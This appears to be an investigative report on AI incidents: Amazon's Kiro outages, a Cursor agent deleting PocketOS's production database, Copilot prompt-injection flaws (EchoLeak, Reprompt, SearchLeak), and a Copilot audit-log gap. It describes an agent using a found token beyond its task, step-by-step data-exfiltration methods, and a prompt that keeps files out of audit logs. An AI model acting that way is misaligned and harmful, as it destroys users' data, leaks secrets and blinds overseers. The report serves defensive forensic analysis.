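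Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. A fair comparison would need the number of production changes made by agents and by people, and the share of each that caused outages, for similar tasks with similar permissions. Investigators cannot get these numbers from the audit log alone if an agent and an engineer share a role and nothing marks the agent's requests. Even if the rates were equal, an agent could cause more outages than a person because it can make far more changes in a day.

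Four records would best test Amazon's explanation of the December outage: the engineer's instruction, Kiro's proposed plan, any approval, and the history of the role's permissions. Amazon has published none of them, and its statements are consistent with two different accounts. The engineer may have approved a plan that clearly proposed deleting a live environment, in which case "user error" would be a reasonable description. Or the engineer may have asked for a minor fix and left Kiro to work unattended, in which case "user error" would conceal the agent's part.

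### The retail outages of March 2026

In March the argument shifted to Amazon's retail business. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. An internal document for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter. Someone removed that reference before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions of the document.

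According to Tom's Hardware, the original briefing note described incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning their effects spread widely, and listed the use of AI tools whose safeguards were "not yet fully established" as a contributing factor. This is good evidence that somebody inside Amazon considered AI a factor, but it doesn't show that they were right or why the line was removed. An editor could have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment, and the reviews of the individual incidents would be the place to check.

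Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that AWS was not affected. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". In the same statement, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that had let a user error spread too far. It had explained the December outage similarly, as a person's mistake that the company's controls had failed to contain.

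The explanation is easier to defend here because a person considered the advice before acting on it. "Unrelated" still goes too far, since the bad advice partly led the engineer to act. An investigator would also face a different problem, because an audit log would correctly name the engineer but contain no trace of the advice. Only a saved conversation with the tool and the old version of the wiki page could show where the mistake began.

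The two sides also disagreed about what changed afterwards. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for Amazon's e-commerce systems, wrote to staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Both statements can be true, because a company can slow down risky changes without requiring that approval.

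By August, one of Kiro's teams was describing a more cautious arrangement for production systems. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the tool calls made by the team's agent only read data, and that the team can put controls on the rest. In the post's example, the agent diagnosed a night-time fault in under 14 minutes and recommended next steps. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and made the decision.

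## PocketOS, April 2026: one API call and three companies

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent it was running deleted its production database, and apparently the backups too, with a single request to its cloud host, Railway. The agent was part of Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS and these three companies each held some of the records of the incident, whereas Amazon had held nearly every record of its own outage. PocketOS's founder and Railway both published the command that deleted the data, which Replit and Amazon never did for their incidents.

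### From a staging task to a deleted volume

PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the incident on X the next day, posting as lifeof_jer. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane does not describe further. It then searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database, which Crane says took nine seconds.

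Within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in public on X. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

Outlets disagree about whether the deletion happened on Friday 24 April or Saturday 25 April. Crane's own account is the better guide, and it supports Friday. He published his post on Saturday, placed the deletion on the previous afternoon and called 23 April "the day before our incident". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database also give 24 April. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would put the deletion on Saturday.

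### What the request shows

Railway lets other software control its service through an API, a set of commands sent over the web. The agent called the API with curl, a command-line program for making web requests. Apart from the address and the token, the request contained one instruction: `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`.

Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the request exactly as Crane posted it, including the shortened volume number. Abdelwahab may have copied it from Crane instead of taking it from Railway's logs. But he added that the request carried a valid token, that the token had access to the whole account, and that the volume held production data, all of which Railway could check.

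The API request identifies the operation and the volume, and the token's permissions explain why Railway's system carried it out. Together they establish what happened, so nobody had to rely on the agent's account. In the Replit incident, the command was identified from what the agent said.

They also explain how a staging task reached production. "Staging" described the agent's job and did not restrict the token. The request has no field for an environment, so Railway's API had only the volume's number and the token's permissions to go on. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, from broadest to narrowest:

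| Kind of access | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, in every workspace |
| Workspace token | One workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth, for third-party apps | The specific permissions a user has granted |

PocketOS's token was an account token. Crane had complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that each was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. He was wrong about environments, since a project token can be confined to one, but he seems to have been right about operations. Changing a live service's domains presumably requires a token that works in production, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that such a token would be limited to changing domains. Even the narrowest token for the job might still have been able to delete the production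 volume.

The request does not show why the agent chose this volume. Staging and production may have shared it, as the agent later hinted and some Hacker News commenters assumed. If so, PocketOS's own set-up was part of the cause, and a token restricted to staging might have deleted the volume too. If the two environments had separate volumes and the agent used the wrong volume number, such a token would have prevented the loss. Railway could settle this from its record of which services used the volume, but Abdelwahab calls it only "a production volume".

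### The confession beside the request

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent's reply began with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", apparently one of its instructions, and then listed its failings. Crane presented the reply as a written confession and as "the agent on the record". As the Replit case showed, each statement in such an account needs support from another source.

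| What the agent wrote | Does the request confirm it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted a volume through the API | Yes | Railway confirmed it |
| Deleting a volume is irreversible | No | Railway later restored the data |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | No | Crane's word; he has not published the instruction |
| It guessed that only staging would be affected | No | None |
| It did not check whether environments shared the volume | No | The transcript or Railway's log of earlier requests could show a check; neither is public |
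| It did not read Railway's documentation first | No | The transcript could show this |
| It was trying to fix the credential mismatch | No | Crane gives the same motive but cites no record for it |

The request therefore confirms what the agent did, but not why. Crane may have taken his explanation of the motive from the agent's answer, and Abdelwahab, who also wrote that nobody told the agent to delete a database, may have taken his from Crane. If so, all three explanations come from the agent's answer.

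The agent also wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given, which Crane repeated as an admission that it broke every safety rule. But one of the two rules it quoted prohibits destructive git commands, such as a forced push or a hard reset, unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume is far worse, as the agent pointed out, but it isn't a git command. The other rule was against guessing. Crane said the rules matched Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, but he did not publish the full set, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them covered this action.

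The transcript of the Cursor session would answer most of these questions. It should show what task the agent had, where it found the token and the volume ID, and whether anyone approved the command. Crane has published only the command and the confession.

Whether anyone approved the agent's actions is the most important question, because Crane's statements about supervision are hard to reconcile. He wrote in his long post that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". But a Hacker News commenter quoted a later post from Crane's account, which described the agent as running in Cursor's plan mode and said it "wasn't autonomous". Crane wrote that Cursor markets this mode as read-only until the user approves a plan. If the agent was in plan mode, either the restriction failed or someone gave approval. A failure is possible, since Crane also cites a Cursor employee who acknowledged "a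 critical bug" in the enforcement of plan mode in December 2025, though another commenter did not believe Crane.

### Rebuilding the bookings

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked every reservation and new customer added since. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, a payment processor. Stripe was still billing his newest customers, but their accounts were missing from the restored database, and he expected the reconciliation to take weeks.

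These records survived because other companies held them in systems that the Railway token could not access. Nobody had made them as backups, so each contained only some of the missing information. A payment record, for example, can show that somebody paid but not which car they had reserved.

Railway had much better copies, though Crane didn't know it. He believed the backups had been inside the deleted volume, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A copy of Railway's backup page from February 2026 already contained this warning. About a year before the incident became a topic on Railway's support forum, tlonny had asked there how to avoid losing production backups this way, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

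The warning covers what happens to the backups but not where Railway stores them. According to Abdelwahab, the request set off a cascading delete, which removes a record and everything that depends on it. This made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper said which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS.

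When Crane posted, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls this "a 30-hour outage", but that is only the time from the deletion to the post. By then PocketOS was running again on old data. It did not get the rest back until Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the same time.

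Cooper told ABC News that his team finished the restoration 30 minutes after he and Crane connected, and Crane agreed. Most of the two days must therefore have gone on something else. Crane told Leib that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out", but by Crane's earlier account Cooper had replied to him on X soon after the deletion. Railway did not explain the delay in its reply. Perhaps Cooper hadn't grasped how serious the deletion was, or support staff didn't know that the offsite copies could help.

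PocketOS could not look for the copies itself because Railway held them, and their absence from the dashboard looked like proof that they were gone. It could only ask, and it got no definite answer for more than a day. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", but neither company has published a comparison of the database before the deletion and after the restoration.

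### PocketOS and the stored token

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected every customer with production data on the platform. His post contains no criticism of PocketOS, which irritated many readers. One Hacker News commenter wrote that they had read to the end looking for the part where he took responsibility and hadn't found it.

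The first criticism of Crane concerns the token, which PocketOS left in a file that the agent could read, on a machine where the agent could run commands. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", as Information Age reported. That is a fair answer to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which blamed the loss partly on "a decision" to give an agent access to production code. By his account, nobody made such a decision. But his reply is a weak defence, because an agent that can read a token and send web requests has whatever access the token gives, whether or not anyone intended it.

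Crane's better defence is that he didn't know what the token could do. He wrote that PocketOS would never have stored it if Railway had warned that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes. Railway later accepted that its process for creating tokens had been unclear.

Crane has no similar answer on backups. PocketOS had no recent copy of its data outside Railway, although rental firms depended on that data every day. Several commenters cited the 3-2-1 rule, which calls for three copies of data on two kinds of storage, with one copy off-site. A recent outside copy would have reduced the loss to a few hours or a day of bookings, and it would also have protected against a disk failure or a careless employee. A user posting as Crane replied that PocketOS had "trusted the backups of a heavily used infrastructure company". Railway's own documentation warned of this risk, though it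 is common for companies to trust their host.

### Railway and the missing delay

Railway already protected customers against accidental deletions in its dashboard by giving them 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. It did not extend this safeguard to its API, the route that software uses, where the same deletion took effect immediately and customers were offered no way to undo it.

Abdelwahab conceded this in the reply that Railway published on 28 April. He wrote that the right kind of token had existed, but that "the path of least resistance" led customers to one with more access than they needed. He also explained that the API had always carried out such commands immediately and that customers' deployment scripts relied on it, although he called the route that the agent used a "legacy endpoint", which makes it sound forgotten. Cooper was less conciliatory in his statement to ABC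 News, describing a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, but he also said that Railway had patched the endpoint.

Railway immediately added a 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the removal of backups. It also promised to review how customers create tokens. The delay is the most valuable of these measures because it protects the data regardless of who sends the request or which token they use.

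Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as approval by text message. Commenters on Hacker News objected that an API has nowhere to type "DELETE", and that an agent trying to finish its task would also send a second request to confirm. One of them had built APIs that respond to a dangerous request by returning a list of what it would destroy and a code needed to proceed. The list could help the agent, or a person watching it, notice the word "production". But only approval through a channel the agent cannot reach would meet Crane's demand, and requiring it would also block every script that legitimately deletes volumes unattended.

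The fix does not cover a volume that is wiped, meaning emptied but kept. In May a customer who had lost production data asked for help in the forum thread *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). A reply there explained that the 48 hours applied only to deleted volumes. In August Railway still warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Guardrails, the product named in the title of Railway's reply, would not have stopped the agent either, because at the time it let administrators restrict only public web domains and public network connections, not deletions.

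### Cursor, Anthropic and the warning in the system card

According to Cursor's documentation, as quoted by Crane, its "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that might damage a production environment. They did not stop this one, and it isn't known whether PocketOS had them switched on. Curl commands are also hard to screen because developers often use curl for harmless requests, and the only sign of danger here was one word in the text it sent. A guardrail that looked for risky programs would have missed it, but one that required approval for every web request would have caught it.

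Like Lemkin's code freeze, Cursor's instructions to the model could not block a command. Crane recognised this and wanted enforcement in the API and the token system. This somewhat weakens his own complaint, because he could not have relied on the rules he had written for the agent either.

Anthropic had described similar behaviour more than two months earlier in its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic warned that the model was at times "overly agentic", taking risky actions without asking. During internal use, one copy of the model needed to submit code to GitHub but wasn't logged in. It searched for a token and used one despite being aware that it belonged to somebody else. Another copy found a token for the chat service Slack and used curl to post a message from its user's account. At PocketOS, too, the agent lacked a working credential, searched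 for a token, and used it through curl.

This makes the search for a token foreseeable, at least to a customer or toolmaker who had read the card. Whether the deletion was foreseeable is less clear, because the card also describes Opus 4.6 as less likely than earlier models to take directly destructive actions. Anthropic reported that better prompting could correct some of the excess initiative in coding, and that it had changed Claude Code, its own coding agent, to reduce it. PocketOS was using Cursor, and it is not public whether Cursor had made comparable changes or what advice, if any, Anthropic gave to companies building on the model.

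Cursor and Anthropic could help settle this, since Cursor may hold a record of the session and Anthropic may hold the model's inputs and outputs. Neither appears to have commented. Leib reported that ABC News had approached both, Live Science was still waiting for an answer from Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either.

On the public evidence, PocketOS and Railway bear most of the responsibility, because each could have prevented the loss on its own. Railway could have applied its existing delay to the API, and PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data elsewhere. Cursor's share depends on whether its approval step failed, was switched off or worked as the user had set it. Anthropic's share depends on what it told companies that sold tools built on its model. Crane had promised to write separately about the model's part in the incident. He also wrote that PocketOS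 had contacted lawyers, but he didn't name anyone it might pursue.

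## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data-theft flaws demonstrated by researchers

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant Microsoft sells to companies for use in Outlook, Word, Teams and its other office software. It answers an employee's questions by searching the emails, files and chats the employee has permission to open. Security researchers have published two flaws, EchoLeak in June 2025 and SearchLeak in June 2026, that let an outsider make Copilot send some of this material to the outsider's own server. Reprompt, a similar flaw in the consumer version, Copilot Personal, came between the two.

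No victim of any of the three Copilot flaws has come forward. At Replit, AWS and PocketOS, something visibly broke, and people traced the damage back to its cause. With the Copilot flaws, researchers established the cause first, by taking data in a demonstration. The forensic question is whether anyone had already used the flaws to take a real company's data. A victim might never notice, because a copied email stays in the mailbox.

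Published accounts sometimes confuse the demonstration with a theft. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, states that the attack directly caused harm, although the discoverers described only their own test. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, calls the EchoLeak flaw the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real, but the case study also states that researchers found the flaw privately and Microsoft patched it before the details became public.

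### EchoLeak, January to June 2025

Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the team had spent about three months studying how Copilot worked. The team reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May, and finished the repair that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

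On 11 June, Aim published its findings and Microsoft published an advisory numbered CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's identifier in a shared public catalogue of known software flaws. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. Gruss thought five months was "on the (very) high side" for a repair. He said it took that long partly because the flaw was new and Microsoft's teams first had to learn about it.

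The discoverers' own account is by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attack has four steps:

1. An outsider emails an employee. The email contains instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about some routine subject, such as the onboarding of new staff. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the email, which the attacker has written to match many such subjects.
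3. Copilot follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive information from its context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The request goes through a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of outside pages, and this service passes it on to the attacker's server, private data included.

The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the email or click on anything. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* and Ravia's account, the attack starts when the employee asks Copilot a question. An investigator would therefore have to look at the time of that question, which could be weeks after the email arrived.

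Copilot also had no tool for sending data out. The browser and the Teams service sent the data by trying to display a picture. A transcript of the session would show a question, a search and an answer, but no tool call that sent data.

### Who would hold the traces

Aim's researchers played both attacker and victim, so they could see the data leave and arrive. In a real attack, three parties would hold the records. Microsoft has not published what it logs internally, so the third column below lists records that its systems could have made.

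| Step | What a customer could hold | What only Microsoft could hold | What only the attacker would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The email, unless someone has deleted it | The filter's assessment of the email | The list of other targets |
| Copilot retrieves it | An audit-log entry with the user, the time and the material Copilot used | The full context that the model received | Nothing |
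| Private data goes into a link | The text of the answer, if the company kept it | The answer as the model first wrote it | Nothing |
| The browser fetches the link | A network log of the request to Teams | The Teams service's log of its onward request | The server log of the request, with the stolen data in it |

The email may be the longest-lasting trace on the customer's side. The employee did not need to open it, so it could sit unread in the mailbox for months. But an investigator would need a reason to pick it out, and the attack removes the most obvious one, a citation in Copilot's answer, by telling Copilot never to cite the email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would see at most what looked like a broken image or link.

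The audit log could connect the email to an answer. By March 2025, while the flaw was still open, Microsoft had documented that each entry included references to the files, sites and other resources behind an answer. *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, reports that some entries lacked file details until Microsoft fixed a fault. But the log is a poor place to look for the link itself. For the details of a conversation, Microsoft refers customers to eDiscovery, its tools for searching stored content in legal cases. Microsoft also offers an interface for exporting prompts and answers, which would let a customer search thousands of answers for links to unfamiliar sites.

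To show that data left the company, an investigator would then have to match the suspicious answer to a request in the network log. Copilot's audit entries do not identify the device, so the match would depend on the user and the time. The network log would also need full web addresses. Many companies record only the site name for encrypted traffic, and here the site belonged to Microsoft Teams, which employees' computers contact all day.

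Current audit entries have a field that, according to Microsoft, records whether Copilot detected a prompt injection in a resource it used. Such a field would have misled anyone investigating an EchoLeak attack, because the email worked by getting past the detector. A search for detected injections would have found nothing even if the company had lost data.

The Teams service's log is the most useful record in the table. Every successful theft by this route had to pass through that service, so Microsoft could have checked all its customers with a single search, which the customers could not run themselves. If Microsoft kept the full addresses, the log would also show what had been taken.

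### "No customers were affected"

Microsoft's assurance was published in several wordings, some stronger than others. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aim's report had allowed the company to act "before our customers were impacted". The advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists "Exploited" as "No". Ravia wrote that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected", but said only that Aim itself was not aware of any. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's position was that there was no evidence of exploitation in the wild.

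A company can truthfully say it has no evidence of exploitation without having looked for any. To know that no customer was affected, it would need to have searched records that would have shown a theft. Microsoft did not describe such a search in its advisory or its statement to Goldman.

A convincing search would have started with the Teams service and looked for requests that came from a Copilot page and went on to a server outside Microsoft. A second pass could have checked stored answers for images written in the format that Copilot's link filter had missed. Microsoft could have tested its search on the data Aim sent out by this route during its research. A search that failed to find Aim's tests would probably have missed an attacker too.

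The search would also have to cover the whole period from when the flaw first became usable, a date nobody has published, to its repair in May 2025. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, so some customers may have been exposed for close to a year or longer. The last few months are the easiest to cover, because Microsoft knew from January 2025 how the attack worked and could have watched for new attempts as they happened. For anything earlier, it would have needed old logs, and it has not disclosed how long it keeps them.

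Customers had much less time, because Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit entries for 180 days by default. A company that started looking on 11 June, the day of the announcement, could see back to mid-December 2024, only weeks before Aim's report. By the end of November 2025, its default log would have contained nothing from before the repair, so a company that had accepted the assurance in June could no longer check it against those entries.

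The assurance may well be true. Aim's specialists needed three months to build the attack, and in the year and a half since, nobody has produced a stolen document or a suspicious email. But victims would have had nothing to notice, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, so others had reason to try the idea on Copilot.

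Microsoft also had an interest in giving this answer, so its assurance carries less weight than Replit's admission that its agent had deleted a customer's data. The safest reading is that Microsoft knew of no theft through EchoLeak. Outsiders can't tell whether it was in a position to know.

### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Two later disclosures, both by the data-security company Varonis, show whether customers got more to work with after EchoLeak.

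The Reprompt attack became public in January 2026, and Microsoft patched the flaw the same month, as TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports. The attack began when the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link with instructions for Copilot embedded in its address. The attacker's server then sent Copilot further instructions, each based on the previous answer, and the theft could continue after the victim had closed the chat. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) points out that the link therefore doesn't show what the attacker went on to take. It might survive in the browser's history, but it contains only the opening instruction.

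Varonis advised users to be careful with links and to read any pre-filled prompt. This may prevent another attack, but it doesn't help someone find out whether a link they clicked in December was malicious. The flaw affected private individuals, who have no security department to keep logs for them, but not companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

SearchLeak applied the same technique to a business product, the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim again had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft page. Copilot treated the text in the link as instructions, searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found, such as the subject line of an email, into the address of an image. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, then fetched the image from the attacker's server, as the Teams service had done in EchoLeak. Even a subject line can be sensitive, because many services put login codes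 there.

SearchLeak could also mislead an investigator. Copilot had a safeguard that turned such images into plain text, but only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already sent the request. An investigator who read the finished answer would see the image address as plain text and might conclude that the safeguard had stopped the attack.

This time the discoverers gave customers something to search for. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) tells security teams to look for Copilot Search links whose query contains web-page code or instructions to put data into image addresses. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, also recommends looking for unusual connections to Bing's image service, and mentions no reports of active exploitation. Both present this as advice for monitoring,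 but because Microsoft had already closed the flaw, it is at least as useful for searching old logs, provided a company has kept them with full web addresses.

Aim's report on EchoLeak contained enough technical detail to build a similar search, but Aim did not suggest one. In the report's question-and-answer section, Aim told readers that their organisation had very likely been at risk, passed on Microsoft's assurance, and recommended its own protective software. Varonis improved on that, but did not discuss whether anyone had already used SearchLeak or say when it told Microsoft. Without that date, customers don't know how much time Microsoft had to watch for attacks.

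Microsoft gave customers no more information about SearchLeak than it had given about EchoLeak a year earlier. Its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), again has "No" in the "Exploited" field and repeats the EchoLeak explanation word for word. Microsoft wrote that it had fully dealt with the problem, that users had no action to take, and that the purpose of the CVE was "to provide further transparency". The advisory contains no pattern to search for, no period of exposure and no explanation of how Microsoft determined that the flaw had not been exploited. Microsoft released it on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published its findings, so customers could not have known during that time what to look for.

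### Who had to act, and who had to be told

Microsoft repaired all three flaws itself. For EchoLeak and SearchLeak, it changed its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything. Nobody blamed the customers, whereas Lemkin and Crane were criticised. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no setting or user behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak.

Microsoft thanked Aim and promised further protective measures, but did not discuss how the flaw arose. Gruss blamed the design weakness behind prompt injection in general, and told Goldman that fixing it would take either ad hoc controls or a new design. Willison traced EchoLeak to the same weakness. On this view, Microsoft was responsible for the gaps in its filters, but the underlying weakness is common to the whole industry. SearchLeak supports this because it reached the same result through a different entry point and a different Microsoft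 service.

The fix may also have shifted some responsibility to customers. Reddy and Gujral write that the patches reportedly added options to exclude outside communications from Copilot's searches in certain contexts. Using these options makes Copilot less helpful, because it may then miss relevant emails from clients and suppliers. But if a company doesn't exclude outside email and suffers another attack like EchoLeak, it would find it harder to argue that it could have done nothing to prevent it.

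Microsoft had to tell customers very little when it assigned a CVE number. Before 2024, customers might not have heard about such flaws at all. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explained that the CVE programme's rules allowed a number for a cloud flaw if customers or others had to act, and that Microsoft assigned numbers on that basis. Its *Toward greater transparency* (2024) changed the policy, promising a CVE for every critical cloud flaw whether or not customers had to act. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both qualified under the new policy, although Microsoft scored SearchLeak at only 6.5 out of 10.

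The new policy went further than the programme required. The programme's updated rules said that a company "SHOULD" disclose a flaw and assign it a number if the flaw could cause significant harm, which encourages disclosure but does not require it. As Microsoft describes the rule, it covers only disclosing that a flaw exists, so a company can follow it without searching for past attacks, explaining how it searched, or helping customers search.

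Microsoft also assumed that many customers would not want to read these notices, and let them filter out any that required no action. "No action" here means that there is nothing to install, so the filter makes sense for a team with hundreds of patches to install. But a company that handles other people's secrets might still have good reason to check its logs, and with the filter on, its security team might never see the notice.

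In its 2022 description, Microsoft wrote that it sends separate notices to affected customers as soon as possible "when we detect impact", so customers whose data was stolen will be told only if Microsoft detects the theft. The same document lists the stages of its response, from receiving a report to testing and deploying a fix and reviewing the process, but doesn't include a search for earlier victims. Microsoft may carry out such searches without describing them. A customer who has received no notice can conclude only that Microsoft did not detect a theft of that customer's data.

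Reddy and Gujral recommend that companies keep their own logs of prompts, sources and outgoing traffic so that they can investigate. For EchoLeak, though, the decisive log belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft could have made its assurance much easier to judge by naming the logs it had searched and the earliest date they covered. Because the flaw was already fixed, this would have told an attacker very little.

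## Microsoft 365 Copilot: file access missing from the audit log

A company that suspects an employee of using Copilot to read a confidential file would normally check the audit log. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman noticed that the log sometimes didn't record which file Copilot had read when it summarised one. Korman is the chief technology officer of Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring to businesses, and he was testing a new Pistachio feature against the log.

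He then found that he could cause the gap deliberately just by asking Copilot to summarize a file and leave out the link to it, as he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. This worked on any file, including ones that Copilot had never opened for him before.

### What the log should contain

When a person opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the audit log gets a FileAccessed event. When Copilot reads the file on that person's behalf, the log gets a CopilotInteraction record instead. Korman thinks this is correct, because the person never opened the file directly. But if the Copilot record omits the file, there is no FileAccessed event to show that Copilot read it.

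According to Microsoft, the AccessedResources field in that record lists every file, email or other item that Copilot used, with its name, location and sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read, created or changed it. The Messages field identifies the prompt and the answer by number but does not contain their text.

Korman describes the log as "empty" after his request. heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an event without the file's name. Copilot therefore seems to have logged that a conversation took place but not which file it read. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) makes the stronger claim that access occurred "without audit log records".

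An investigator can still tell from an entry with no files that someone used Copilot at that moment. The entry isn't suspicious by itself, because asking Copilot to reword a paragraph would presumably also leave an entry with no files.

### Six weeks with Microsoft

Korman reported the fault immediately. On 7 July Microsoft's security response team marked his report "reproducing", meaning it was trying to repeat what he had seen. When he went back on 10 July to gather more evidence, Copilot was already behaving differently, although Microsoft's published process leaves work on a fix to a later stage called "develop". Korman suspected that Microsoft had changed the product and would now tell him it couldn't reproduce the fault. He asked what was going on, and the team changed the status to "develop" without explaining.

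heise online treats the change of 10 July as a fix that Microsoft had apparently rolled out silently. But on 2 August Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August. Nobody has published what the log recorded between those dates, so it is safest to treat the whole period up to 17 August as unreliable.

Korman then asked when the flaw would get a CVE number. Microsoft replied that it assigned these "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach customers automatically. He pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's 2024 promise to assign one to every critical cloud flaw. Microsoft answered that he might not have "full visibility" into its approach, and that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical", a rating it had not previously mentioned to him. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it also had no plans to tell customers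 about the flaw.

After Korman published his account on 19 August, Tony Redmond of Office 365 IT Pros tried Korman's method, asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. This time the audit record included the files, so the fix worked in at least one independent test.

Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect and co-founder of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the fault a year earlier. According to heise online, Bargury did so in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) reports that he gave two sessions there on Copilot's weaknesses. The fault was therefore probably present for at least a year, and anyone who had followed Bargury's work could have known how to use it. Microsoft has not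 said when the fault began.

### What an absent entry proves

Suppose a sales manager leaves in June 2025 to start a competing firm, and her old employer wants to know whether she used Copilot to read its price list. If the price list appears in the log, she did, since the fault left files out of the log and nothing suggests that it added any. But its absence would be much weaker evidence that she didn't than it would be in a reliable log.

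How strongly a missing entry suggests that she didn't read the list depends on how often Copilot left files out of the log. Suppose the employer starts out thinking it equally likely that she did or didn't read the list through Copilot. If Copilot omitted one file in 20 at random, the missing entry would lower the probability that she read it from 50% to about 5%, so it would still be fairly good evidence that she didn't. If she knew how to keep Copilot from logging the file and did so every time, there would be no entry whether she had read the list or not, and the probability would stay at 50%.

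Both rates are invented because nobody has published real ones. Korman wrote that any company with Copilot licences probably had an incorrect log. He found the fault by accident, which suggests it wasn't rare, but he gave no count. He couldn't show a screenshot of an accidental case because Copilot had shortened his chat history. The log was least reliable for users who had a reason to hide what they read, the people an investigator would worry about most.

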